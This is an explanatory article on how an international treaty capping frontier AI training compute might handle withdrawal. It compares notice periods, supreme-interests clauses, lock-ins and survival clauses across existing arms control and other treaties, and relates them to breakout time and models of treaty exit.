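# Withdrawal clauses for an international AI treaty

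## What is a withdrawal clause, and why does its wording matter for AI?

A withdrawal clause is the part of a treaty that sets out when and how a state may leave while the treaty stays in force for the others. It usually appears near the end of the text. Many treaties call withdrawal "denunciation", and the legal scholar Laurence Helfer treats the two words as synonyms in *Terminating Treaties*. Withdrawal differs from termination, which ends the treaty for all its parties, and from suspension, in which a party stops carrying out its obligations for a time without leaving.

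A few months' difference in the time between announcing withdrawal and leaving could matter a great deal for a treaty limiting frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), though it seldom matters much for a tax or fisheries treaty. No such AI treaty exists, but suppose one caps the computation that any member may use to train a model and lets members leave on three months' notice. A government that gives notice on 1 March must respect the cap until 1 June, but it can spend those months lining up electricity, engineers and data. On 1 June it can lawfully start training the model that the treaty forbade. If training takes four months, the model will be finished at the start of October. The other members would have seven months from the notice to talk the government out of it, prepare defences or start training models of their own. They would have less time if the government secretly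 started training before June.

### The parts of the clause

Exit clauses vary a good deal, but drafters put them together from a small stock of parts. An invented clause for an AI treaty, with all of those parts in it, might run:

> This Treaty is of unlimited duration. No Party may give notice of withdrawal during the first three years. After that, a Party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events concerning frontier AI have jeopardized its supreme interests. It shall notify the Depositary and all other Parties six months in advance and state those events. It shall keep its AI chips open to inspection for two years after its withdrawal.

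The first sentence sets the treaty's duration. A treaty of unlimited duration runs until the parties agree to end it, while a fixed-term treaty expires on a set date unless they extend it. A state that is unhappy with a fixed-term treaty may therefore only have to wait for it to expire. Fixed terms are common. Helfer cites a random sample of 146 treaties, two-thirds of which had a finite duration.

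The ban on early notice is a lock-in period, but the invented clause leaves the start of its three years undefined. In some treaties, the period runs from the day the treaty enters into force, and in others from each state's own ratification. Under the first method, a state that joined an AI treaty in its fourth year could give notice the next day. Helfer also lists treaties that allow exit only at fixed intervals or when a particular event occurs, and others that a state may leave whenever it likes.

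Most exit clauses require no particular grounds. The main exceptions are arms control treaties, which are the source of the supreme-interests clause, a condition worded in terms of "extraordinary events" and "supreme interests". The word "decides" makes this condition self-judging, meaning that the state invoking it determines for itself whether the events have occurred and how grave they are, so a government set on leaving will seldom find the condition unmet. In his *Second report on the law of treaties* (1963), prepared while he was drafting rules for the UN's International Law Commission, Sir Humphrey Waldock saw the same danger in grounds for escape generally, because a state could assert one and make itself "the judge of the validity of its own assertion". He proposed tying such rights to a procedure.

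The procedural part of a withdrawal clause mainly covers whether a state must give reasons and whom it must notify. A notice of withdrawal is ordinarily a letter of two or three paragraphs that gives a date but no explanation. Arms control treaties are the most likely to require an explanation. The state sends the letter to the depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty and receives formal notices. Drafters can add other recipients, such as the remaining parties or the UN Security Council. The state may revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect, so it can use the notice as a threat. Helfer counts bargaining leverage among the main reasons states withdraw or talk of withdrawing.

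The notice period then runs from the formal announcement to the day the state's obligations end, usually six or twelve months later. Until that day, the treaty still binds all parties, including the departing state, which remains responsible after it leaves for any earlier breaches. Helfer regards these rules as a deterrent to opportunistic exits, since a state cannot quit one day and break the treaty the next. For AI, how much they deter depends on how the notice period compares with the time it takes to build what the treaty prohibits.

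The last sentence of the invented clause is a survival clause, a rule that some obligations continue after withdrawal. Without one, a departing state no longer has to perform the treaty, though it keeps any liabilities it has already incurred and any duties it has under general international law. Many investment treaties have survival clauses that protect existing investments for ten, fifteen or twenty years after the treaty ends.

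A state that skips a required step in withdrawing is still legally a party to the treaty, even if it announces that it has left. If it then stops meeting its obligations, it may be in breach.

### When the treaty has no exit clause

Negotiators sometimes omit an exit clause, and they do so more often in security treaties than in others. Helfer reports a 2010 study by Koremenos and Nau of 142 randomly chosen treaties, which found that 60 per cent had an exit clause but more than half of the security agreements did not. Most of the treaties were bilateral, so the figures may not hold for large multilateral ones. When a treaty has no exit clause, the default rules come from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which governs how states make, interpret and end treaties.

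Under Article 54 of the Convention, a state may leave a treaty in line with the treaty's own provisions, or at any time if all the parties consent after consultation. Article 56 covers treaties that have no provision on termination, denunciation or withdrawal. A state may not leave such a treaty unless the parties can be shown to have intended to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state relying on either exception must give twelve months' notice.

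Much depends on "the nature of the treaty", which the Convention does not define. Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, reporting to the International Law Commission in 1957, assumed that a treaty without an exit clause lasts until all the parties agree to end it, with exceptions for types such as alliances and commercial treaties. Waldock preferred to use lists. He would have let states leave treaties of alliance, trade and technical or scientific co-operation, among others, and would have kept peace treaties, boundary treaties and disarmament treaties in force indefinitely. The drafters disagreed over the lists and settled on Article 56, with its undefined phrase, as a compromise.

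An AI treaty that capped training would look like a disarmament treaty, which in Waldock's view a state could not leave. But if the treaty also set up joint safety research, a government that wanted to leave could call it a treaty on scientific co-operation and claim an implied right to withdraw. The final text of Article 56 does not settle that argument.

States have not always followed Article 56 of the Vienna Convention. Senegal denounced two law-of-the-sea conventions in 1971 although neither had an exit clause, and the United Kingdom refused to accept that Senegal could do so. The United States said its withdrawal from a protocol on consular disputes took effect immediately, ignoring the twelve months' notice that Article 56 requires. It is also an open question whether the article binds states that never joined the Vienna Convention. This is awkward for an AI treaty because the United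 States has signed the Convention but not ratified it.

The best-known dispute over the rule began in 1997, when North Korea tried to withdraw from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a central UN human rights treaty with no exit clause. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, responded with a general comment addressing both exceptions in Article 56. On intention, it concluded that the omission was deliberate, since the Covenant's First Optional Protocol and other human rights conventions of the same period did provide for withdrawal. On the nature of the treaty, it reasoned that the rights belong to the people living in a state's territory and that a change of government cannot take them away, so the Covenant lacked the temporary character of treaties that a state may quit.

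The UN Secretary-General also rejected the denunciation, but on the basis of Article 54, under which North Korea could withdraw only if every other party consented. Denmark wrote that it did not consent. North Korea appears to have given way. It submitted a long-overdue report to the Committee in 2000 and took part when the Committee examined it the following year.

Only some of this would apply to AI. If governments signed a compute cap without an exit clause but included one in a companion agreement, the omission would look deliberate, just as it did to the Committee. The argument from inhabitants' rights would be much harder to make, since a cap on training is a bargain between governments. North Korea's return is weak evidence that Article 56 can hold a state that badly wants to leave, because staying in the Covenant only required it to submit a report and attend a hearing. Staying under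 an AI cap could require a government to forgo a capability it considers vital.

A state might also invoke Article 62, which permits withdrawal after an unforeseen and fundamental change in circumstances. Those circumstances must have been a basis for the parties' consent, and the change must radically transform their remaining obligations. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that one such change might be a non-member coming close to having more advanced AI than the members have.

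### Breakout time

Breakout means openly abandoning a treaty's limits to build what it forbids. Breakout time is the time from starting that effort to having the forbidden capability. The idea is familiar from nuclear arms control, where analysts estimate how long a state would need to produce enough material for one weapon.

The breakout time and the notice period together give a rough measure of how much warning the other parties get. If the departing state keeps to the treaty until its notice runs out, they get the notice period plus the breakout time, which in the invented case was three months plus four, or seven months. If the state starts in secret on the day it gives notice, they get only the breakout time. In that case, if breakout takes less time than the notice period, the state could have its model before it has lawfully left the treaty.

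How long breakout takes depends on what the treaty controls. The drafts published so far assume a compute cap, a limit on the computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). They also include monitoring of the specialised chips used for training and inspections by an international body. In analysing how such an agreement might end, Finke uses the cap from a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues and supposes that China and the members of NATO have signed.

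Finke points out that models trained under a cap would still improve, because data and algorithms would keep getting better. A training run of a given size should therefore yield a more capable model each year. Breakout time would then tend to shrink as the treaty aged, and a notice period that was long enough at signature might be too short five years later.

How soon a departing state could train a new AI system also depends on its hardware. A government whose chips are already in working data centres only has to complete the training run, while one that must first build the data centres needs longer (Finke puts the fastest construction so far at about four months). Inspectors could tell the other parties which situation applied, but only while the departing state was still required to admit them. Under some proposals, the parties would also jointly hold digital keys to one another's AI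 infrastructure, so that any of them could stop training by withholding its key. Finke assumes that no such system is in place and that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

A longer notice period is not necessarily better, because it protects the parties from one another but leaves them more exposed to states outside the treaty. Finke's main worry is that a state that never signed could acquire enough chips to draw level with the members. They would then want to be free of the cap in time to stay ahead, and a long notice period would delay them.

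### Where diplomacy stands

No binding international limit on frontier AI exists. The nearest thing to a negotiation is a dialogue that the United States and China agreed on during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the two governments plan to exchange views on risks and benefits and open a channel for AI incidents, though the White House did not define an incident. The United States calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Treaty drafts use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for AI more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks.

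The Chinese commerce ministry said Chinese and US officials had already held a first exchange on AI during trade talks that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The next was due by November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected a session in Shenzhen to cover how to test models and a direct line for alerts, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). As of 17 November, two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the governments had not announced a separate date for the session or said who would staff the alert line, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

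It is unclear whether the session took place. Bessent reported a different result. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. In the Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urges the two countries to guard against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but the military understanding is not mentioned. Neither account mentions a separate session of the dialogue or any limit on training, though officials may have met without publicity. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

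Nothing in these talks comes close to a compute cap with inspections, and the American government has ruled out much of what such a cap would need. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September visit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. If these talks did produce a binding limit, it would probably begin with two parties, and a treaty between two states ends when either one withdraws.

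## How do existing treaties let states leave?

Drafters of an exit clause for an AI treaty will probably start from an older clause. The table below gives the exit terms of sixteen treaties, taken from the treaties' own articles because second-hand summaries can be wrong. For example, the appendix to Finke's paper gives the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) a notice period of six months, but Article X of the treaty sets three.

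The first twelve treaties concern weapons or military security, and the last four do not. In the grounds column, "supreme interests" refers to the supreme-interests clause. "Statement of events" means that the notice must describe the extraordinary events behind the decision to withdraw.

| Treaty and subject | Duration | Grounds | Notice period | Who receives notice | Special conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
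| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 (warships) | To 31 December 1936, then until a party ends it | None | Two years | US government, which informs the others | One notice ends the treaty for all; parties may suspend it in wartime |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 (nuclear tests above ground and under water) | Unlimited | Supreme interests | Three months | All other parties | None |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 (including weapons in orbit) | Not stated | None | One year | Depositary governments | No notice in the treaty's first year |
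| NPT, 1968 (spread of nuclear weapons) | 25 years; made indefinite in 1995 | Supreme interests | Three months | All other parties, UN Security Council | Statement of events |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Supreme interests | Three months | All other parties, Security Council | Statement of events |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 (US and Soviet missile defences) | Unlimited | Supreme interests | Six months | The other party | Statement of events |
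| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 (US and Soviet ground-launched missiles) | Unlimited | Supreme interests | Six months | The other party | Statement of events |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Unlimited | Supreme interests | 90 days | All other parties, Executive Council, depositary, Security Council | Statement of events; duties under other international law continue |
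| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 (all nuclear tests; not in force) | Unlimited | Supreme interests | Six months | All other parties, Executive Council, depositary, Security Council | Statement of events |
| Ottawa Convention, 1997 (anti-personnel mines) | Unlimited | None, but the state must explain its reasons in full | Six months | All other parties, depositary, Security Council | No exit during armed conflict |
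| New START, 2010 (US and Russian nuclear forces; expired 2026) | Ten years, plus up to five | Supreme interests | Three months | The other party | Statement of events |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | Supreme interests | Twelve months | Depositary | Statement of events; no exit during armed conflict |
| Energy Charter Treaty, 1994 (energy investment and trade) | Not stated | None | One year | Depositary | Five-year lock-in; existing investments keep protection for 20 years |
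| Rome Statute, 1998 (International Criminal Court) | Not stated | None | One year | UN Secretary-General | Duties from before the exit continue |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 (climate) | Not stated | None | One year | Depositary | Three-year lock-in |
| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 (not in force) | Not stated | None | Three to four months | Council of Europe's Secretary General | None |

Nine of the twelve security treaties set some condition on a state's reasons for leaving and let it leave within six months. The Energy Charter Treaty, the Rome Statute and the Paris Agreement require no reason but make a state wait a year. There are exceptions to both patterns. The Outer Space Treaty has the same terms as the Paris Agreement, but without the long initial period during which states cannot withdraw, and the nuclear prohibition treaty requires both a reason and a year's wait. A three-month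 notice period is short by general standards. Finke, using data from Koremenos and Nau, puts four months at the 28th percentile among 86 agreements.

The waiting period is harder to get around than the requirement to give reasons. Under a supreme-interests clause, the withdrawing state judges for itself whether its reasons are sufficient, but it cannot shorten a six-month wait by what it writes in its notice. If the other members of an AI treaty mainly need time, the usual security clause is strict about reasons when it should be strict about the length of the wait. However, the governments that wrote the first such clause had grounds for wanting a quick exit.

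### Moscow, July 1963

The supreme-interests clause dates from the talks between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union on the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The American and British delegations brought a draft listing the events that would justify leaving. According to *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005), these included another party's failure to meet its obligations and nuclear explosions by a non-member that might endanger the departing state's security. Under the draft, a state that wished to leave could also ask for a conference of all the parties to assess the situation.

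China was the most important non-member. Nobody expected it to join, and it tested its first bomb the following year. Bunn and Timerbaev, who both later negotiated the NPT, explain that some US senators might have refused to approve a treaty that barred the United States from resuming above-ground tests even if China began its own.

The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, at first wanted no exit clause. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17* records his argument that the parties should be strengthening the agreement, and that a provision for leaving would weaken it. The next day the Soviet side offered one anyway, which would let a state leave in "extraordinary circumstances".

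The chief American negotiator, Averell Harriman, objected that this "might be almost anything". His instructions, set out in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*, were to replace the phrase with a reference to a nuclear explosion in one of the prohibited environments. He also wanted a time limit, so that no state could justify leaving by citing an explosion in the distant past. Harriman hinted that the talks might fail over the point.

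Gromyko answered that it was improper for a treaty to accuse a future violator, even an unnamed one. He also thought the argument rather pointless, since any state that decided to leave would be exercising its sovereign rights whatever the text allowed. Lord Hailsham, for Britain, asked whether the Soviet Union would object to any mention of a nuclear event, even one that did not imply a violation. Gromyko replied, "Yes, indeed!" and added that broader language would cover explosions and that everyone would understand it to refer to them.

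The Soviet wording alarmed Washington. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* said that it would make the whole treaty "subject to cancellation on 90 day notice for any reason whatever" and that the Senate would undoubtedly reject it. The telegram also gave Harriman a reply to Gromyko's point about sovereignty. A state always has the power to abandon a treaty when its supreme interests are in danger, but it has the right to do so only if another party has violated the treaty, international law recognises an exception, or the treaty itself provides for withdrawal. On this view, an exit clause does not reduce sovereignty, and it spares a government from breaking its word in circumstances where everyone would have agreed it could leave.

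The two sides settled the matter on 22 July by adjusting a translation. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22* shows that Harriman proposed keeping the Russian text of the Soviet clause but changing "contents" to "subject matter" and "extraordinary circumstances" to "extraordinary events" in the English. Gromyko accepted. The Americans had obtained a link to the treaty's subject, but no list of events, time limit or conference.

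Article IV of the finished treaty, as published by the British foreign ministry (FCDO, 1964), lets a party withdraw if it decides that such events have jeopardized "the supreme interests of its country". The party must give the others three months' notice but does not have to tell them what the events were.

The length of the notice period caused much less trouble than the grounds for withdrawal. Harriman told Gromyko on 19 July that a nine-month notification period could be lengthened or shortened if the Soviet side wished. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963) reports that at a meeting in Washington two days later, one participant found 60 to 90 days acceptable and preferred shorter notice. The memorandum does not explain this preference, but it would be consistent with the worry about China, since a government that may need to respond to a rival outside the treaty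 would not want to wait long to withdraw.

Finke also worries about states outside an AI agreement. The Partial Test Ban Treaty's three-month notice period for withdrawal suits a threat from outside states, but it is a poor precedent if members have more to fear from one another.

### What later treaties changed

American and Soviet negotiators reused the clause for the NPT in 1968 but added two requirements. A departing state had to notify the UN Security Council as well as the other parties, and it had to state the extraordinary events that led it to leave. Bunn and Timerbaev trace both requirements to the Council's authority under the UN Charter to deal with threats to peace, which a withdrawal might create. Most delegations at the Geneva disarmament talks accepted the wording. Egypt welcomed it because it thought states should not have absolute discretion to withdraw. Brazil wanted more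 grounds for leaving but found little support.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 copied the NPT's withdrawal terms almost unchanged. The ABM Treaty of the same year kept the statement of events but dropped the requirement to notify the Security Council and doubled the notice period from three months to six. The INF Treaty of 1987 used the same terms. Because these treaties had only two parties, one party's withdrawal would end the limits for both, and the notice period was also the time the other had to prepare. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, signed in 1991, also required six months' notice, but New START, its eventual successor, went back to three, so notice periods have not steadily lengthened.

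The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty have the longest lists of recipients for withdrawal notices. Each adds the depositary and an Executive Council, the smaller governing body of the organisation that oversees the treaty. Notifying such a council could be useful under an AI treaty, because it would already receive the inspectors' reports and could compare them with the departing state's account. The Chemical Weapons Convention also specifies that leaving does not release a state from its duties under other rules of international law, in particular the 1925 Geneva Protocol against the use of chemical weapons.

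None of these treaties defines an extraordinary event, and governments have come to interpret the term more broadly. In August 1995, a year before the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opened for signature, President Clinton said he would be prepared, in consultation with Congress, to withdraw and resume testing if the secretaries of defense and energy could no longer certify with high confidence the safety or reliability of a weapon type critical to the American deterrent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IX* reproduces the statement.

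In 1963 the United States wanted the event allowing withdrawal to be a nuclear explosion. For Clinton, that event was a fault in the country's own arsenal and involved no act by another state. A party to an AI treaty could similarly argue that its extraordinary event was a weakness at home, such as discovering that the models it was allowed to train could no longer protect its networks.

The Ottawa Convention dropped the supreme-interests clause. Any party may leave without deciding that its supreme interests are in danger, but its notice must include "a full explanation of the reasons" (quoted in Helfer). This is slightly looser than the older clause, which requires a state to assert that something grave has happened in connection with the treaty's subject. Under the Ottawa Convention, a state could explain that mines are cheap and its budget is tight. The 2017 nuclear prohibition treaty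 brought the supreme-interests clause back, with a longer notice period than any other treaty in the table that uses it.

### Lock-in periods

Under Article 28 of the Paris Agreement, a state may give notice of withdrawal only after the agreement has been in force for that state for three years, and the withdrawal takes effect at least a year later. A state that joins late must also wait three years before giving notice. President Trump announced the first American withdrawal in June 2017, but because of these rules it did not take effect until November 2020.

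In *Never Let Me Go*, Huikuri and Shim (2024) calculated an "effective commitment period" for some 2,500 bilateral investment treaties. This is how long a treaty would legally stay in force after ratification if a state moved to end it the next day. By the same calculation, the period is four years for the Paris Agreement, six for the Energy Charter Treaty, which has a five-year lock-in, and five for the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which has a four-year lock-in and a year's notice. For the NPT it is three months, because a new member may give notice at once if it decides that the treaty's condition for withdrawal holds.

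A lock-in period restricts withdrawal only until it ends. After its third year, a Paris Agreement member can leave at any time on one year's notice. That suits a climate agreement, where the danger is that a newly elected government will withdraw before anyone has built the institutions, but it suits a compute cap less well. If breakout time shrinks as the treaty ages, the lock-in would hold members in only while a breakout was still slow.

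The Washington Naval Treaty bound five naval powers until the end of 1936 and continued after that unless one of them gave two years' notice. No power had to give a reason. Strictly, this was a termination clause, since one power's notice ended the treaty for all five. They all had to meet within a year of the notice, which left at least another year to negotiate a replacement while the limits were still binding. None of the later arms control treaties in the table requires as much notice.

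### Withdrawal in wartime

A state that leaves the Ottawa Convention must wait six months, and if it is engaged in an armed conflict when that period ends, it stays bound until the conflict ends. This keeps a government from dropping the mine ban during a war, when its army is most likely to want the weapons. The nuclear prohibition treaty applies the same rule after twelve months.

Helfer cites an example from the law of war, the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians. A state's withdrawal from one of the conventions ordinarily takes effect a year after it gives notice. But if it gives notice while involved in a conflict, it remains bound until the parties have made peace and finished releasing and repatriating the people the convention protects.

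The Geneva rule delays a state's exit if the state is at war when it gives notice, while the newer treaties delay it if the state is at war when the notice period ends. A government that gave notice in peacetime and was at war six months later would still be bound by the mine ban. The Geneva rule would not delay its exit beyond the ordinary year's notice.

Article XXII of the 1922 Washington naval treaty allowed a power at war to suspend most of its obligations for the period of hostilities if, in its own opinion, the war affected its naval defence. It had to notify the other powers, who would then consult with it on temporary changes to the treaty. If they could not agree, any of them could suspend their obligations too. Suspension left the treaty formally in force, so a power at war did not have to end it.

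An AI cap could follow either approach, though neither would apply to a peacetime race. A wartime hold would bind a government when it most wanted a more capable model, so it might be the first rule the government broke. A right to suspend would better reflect what governments do in wars, but a model whose training finished during a suspension would still exist when the suspension ended.

### The Energy Charter's twenty years

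The Energy Charter Treaty protects foreign investors in energy projects against expropriation and unfair treatment, and lets them take a government to arbitration. When a state leaves, existing investments there stay protected for twenty years from the day the withdrawal takes effect, so a foreign company that already owns a power station could still bring a claim nearly two decades later. Investments made after that day are not protected. The departing state's own investors keep the same twenty-year protection for their existing investments in other member countries.

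With the lock-in and the notice period combined, a government that immediately regretted joining would need six years to leave and would owe treaty protection to some investors for twenty more. The drafters were thinking of assets that take decades to pay for themselves. Investors would not fund a pipeline on a promise that the host government could cancel in a year.

The Rome Statute has a more modest survival clause. A state that leaves the International Criminal Court must still pay what it owes and co-operate with investigations that began while it was a member. Otherwise, it need only notify the UN Secretary-General in writing and wait a year. Tajikistan gave notice on 20 November 2026, and its withdrawal will take effect on 20 November 2027, according to the United Nations' *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* (2026).

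Both survival clauses cover things that already exist when a state leaves, investments in one case and investigations in the other. The nearest equivalent under a compute cap would be the chips and data centres that inspectors had already registered.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty written specifically for AI, has its own withdrawal clause. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in September 2024. The convention obliges its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they or companies use AI. It does not cap computation or capability. Article 16 comes closest by requiring each party to assess for itself whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

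Article 35 of the Council of Europe convention lets any party withdraw at any time by notifying the organisation's Secretary General. The party need not give a reason, and there is no lock-in period or survival clause. Withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period ends, so a notice received on 31 March takes effect on 1 July, and one received on 1 April takes effect on 1 August.

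Nobody needs the withdrawal clause yet because the convention is not in force. It enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not China. Only the European Union has ratified it, on 15 May 2026. Four more ratifications are needed, and at least three must come from member states because the EU is not one.

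The convention departs from the pattern in the other treaties by requiring neither a reason nor a long wait. Its parties lose little by allowing this, because a government that left would regain some freedom in how it regulates AI without putting its neighbours in any more immediate danger. If drafters copied Article 35 into a compute cap, a government could lawfully begin the forbidden training run three or four months after giving notice, without giving a reason.

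## Do easy exits strengthen or weaken a treaty?

Easy exits can strengthen a treaty by making it safer to join, since a government that regrets signing can leave. They can also weaken it, because membership is worth less when every other government can leave too. Both effects could be large under a compute cap. A government would hesitate to give up a powerful technology if it couldn't reverse the decision, or if its rival could withdraw on three months' notice.

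### Exit as insurance

In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, Helfer compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. Governments negotiating a treaty do not know how the other members will behave, how burdensome compliance will be or how a court might interpret the text. An easy exit limits the damage if things go badly. Other things being equal, a treaty with an exit clause should therefore attract more members than the same treaty without one, and those members should be willing to promise more.

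Easy exits can weaken a treaty because any party can leave, or threaten to, whenever the treaty becomes inconvenient. Governments that would rather cooperate then have less reason to spend money on carrying it out. Under a compute cap, a government that expected its rival to leave might keep spare chips and an experienced team on standby so that it could resume training quickly. If several governments did this, breakout times would shorten without anyone breaking a rule.

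Helfer (2005) warns in *Exiting Treaties* that if exit is very difficult, states may refuse to sign, or may sign and later violate the treaty if compliance becomes unexpectedly burdensome. A state that gives notice has at least made its plans public and opened itself to scrutiny. Helfer sees this as a kind of respect for international law, especially where states could often cheat in secret, but accepts that a departure can also discredit the treaty in the eyes of others.

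The best reason to put an exit right in an AI treaty is probably that it lets a government leave openly instead of cheating. The other members would much rather be notified of a withdrawal than discover a hidden data centre. But this argument applies only to governments that would otherwise have cheated. An easy exit may also tempt a government to leave when it would otherwise have stayed and kept to the cap.

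Exit rights also give some members more influence than others. In the 1970s and 1980s the United States withdrew from the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. It used the loss of its funding to press both bodies to change, and later rejoined them. Under an AI cap, the countries with the most chips would have similar leverage, since their departure would endanger the others most.

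### How the risk of exit limits cooperation

The economists Richardson and Stähler (2018), in *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit*, put the cost of possible exit into a mathematical model. Two countries agree on how closely to cooperate over two periods. Their agreement fixes a number, λ, between 0 and 1, which is the weight each country's policy must give to the other's welfare. If W is the home country's welfare and W* the foreign country's, the home country must choose the policy that maximises

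W + λW*

and the foreign country the policy that maximises W* + λW. At λ = 0, each looks after itself. At λ = 1, each counts the other's welfare as fully as its own, which produces the largest total gain.

The two countries know their circumstances for the first period but not yet for the second. Either may leave once the second period begins, which would end the agreement. A country leaves if it would then do better with no agreement. That is more likely when λ is high, because a deep agreement can require a country to do a lot for a partner that does little in return.

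Richardson and Stähler prove that if full cooperation (λ = 1) carries any risk of exit, the countries do best to stop short of it, but they should not lower λ so far that exit becomes impossible. Close to λ = 1 the total gain is almost flat, so lowering λ slightly gives up very little of it and noticeably reduces the expected loss from a breakdown. At the level where exit just becomes impossible, raising λ slightly brings a solid gain and adds almost nothing to the expected loss. The best agreement available to the countries therefore carries some risk of collapse, and that risk does not mean that the negotiators were careless.

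A more specific version of the model shows how depth affects the decision to leave. Let θ measure how much policy matters to the home country in the second period, and θ* how much it matters to the foreign country. If each country's policy affects the other equally, the home country leaves when

θ < θ*√(λ/2)

The shallower agreement (λ = 0.5) survives a wider gap between the two countries' interests, because a country leaves only if its stake is less than half its partner's. Under the deeper agreement (λ = 1), a country leaves if its stake is less than about 71 per cent of its partner's.

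Richardson and Stähler also ran simulations in which the future became steadily less predictable. With two identical countries, the best λ first fell and then rose, because once uncertainty was high, a shallower agreement did little to prevent exit. They then made one country almost twice as sensitive to the other's policies as the other was to the first's. This time the best λ kept falling as uncertainty grew, and the less sensitive country was always more likely to leave. If the same holds for AI, the state with less to gain from its rival's restraint would be more likely to leave.

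Governments that expected quick exits from an AI treaty might settle for a higher compute cap. That could make quick exits a bigger problem, because states could lawfully train models closer to the forbidden ones, and a state that left would need less additional work to build a forbidden model.

The model seems to contradict Helfer, who expects exit rights to make deeper commitments possible, but the disagreement comes mostly from their different assumptions. In Richardson and Stähler's model, total welfare always rises with cooperation, and the countries can pay each other at the outset so that both benefit. Neither stays out for fear of being trapped, so exit has no value as insurance and only destroys gains. Helfer is concerned with governments that would refuse to sign without a way out. In 1963, some American senators might have rejected a test ban because it lacked one. The model gives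 the United States and China a reason to leave an exit clause out of an AI cap only if both would accept the cap without one.

### What negotiators choose

Governments usually want a way out. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) examines a random sample of 234 agreements registered with the United Nations. Seventy per cent have withdrawal provisions, and 19 per cent have escape clauses, which let a member set aside particular obligations for a time without leaving. Only 13 agreements, about 6 per cent, have no withdrawal provision, no escape clause and no limit on their duration. Koremenos argues that the conditions on such clauses, including notice periods, are meant to stop states from using them opportunistically.

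An earlier study, *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010), relates the length of a treaty's notice period for withdrawal to the problem the treaty had to overcome. It covers 86 agreements, 24 of them environmental.

Koremenos and Nau found longer notice periods in treaties with an "enforcement problem", meaning that members could gain by defecting. This is probably because notice takes away the advantage of surprise. A "commitment problem" arises when a government's promise is doubtful because that government or its successor may later change course. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer 2019) reports Koremenos's finding that treaties with this problem are more likely to have long initial waiting periods, or lock-ins.

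A compute cap would have both problems. Each member would be tempted to train a larger model while the others held back, and a member's new leaders could dislike the cap. If AI negotiators followed the general pattern, they would choose a long notice period and a lock-in.

Arms control negotiators have mostly not followed this pattern. Their treaties have severe enforcement problems, yet most of those with a supreme-interests clause let a state withdraw on three or six months' notice. Concern about states outside the treaty, which shaped the 1963 clause, may explain part of this. The pattern is weakest among the treaties that most resemble an AI cap. It also covers only what negotiators wrote, so it doesn't show whether longer notice kept states in any treaty.

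Investment treaties show the choice in more detail, because there are thousands of them on the same subject. In their 2024 draft, Huikuri and Shim sorted 2,519 by type of exit clause. Only 3 per cent allow a state to leave at any time, while 49 per cent allow it at any time after an initial term. Another 35 per cent allow it only during a set window, and renew automatically if neither government uses it. The treaty between Oman and the Belgium-Luxembourg union renews for another twenty years in that case.

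The commitments range from six months to 51 years. Huikuri and Shim calculate these totals by adding the initial term, the notice period and the years of any survival clause. The survival clause raises the Energy Charter Treaty's total from six years to 26.

Huikuri and Shim explain the variation by a dilemma facing countries whose companies invest abroad. The investors' home country wants to bind the host government for as long as possible, but the treaty binds both countries equally, and voters at home may later demand environmental or health rules that foreign investors could challenge. Huikuri and Shim expected democratic home countries to accept long commitments mainly when the partner was an autocracy, whose promises to investors they trusted least. They expected autocratic home countries to draw no such distinction.

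Their regressions support both expectations. The main one covers 1,287 treaties and corrects for observing only signed treaties by estimating how likely each pair of countries was to sign one. For the most democratic investor countries, the coefficients imply that each extra point on the partner's ten-point democracy score is associated with a commitment about three months shorter. Over the whole scale, the difference is roughly two years and eight months, which is modest compared with a range of fifty years. The published article, *Balancing International Commitments and Democratic Accountability* (Huikuri and Shim 2025), also explains exit clauses by domestic uncertainty and doubts about commitment.

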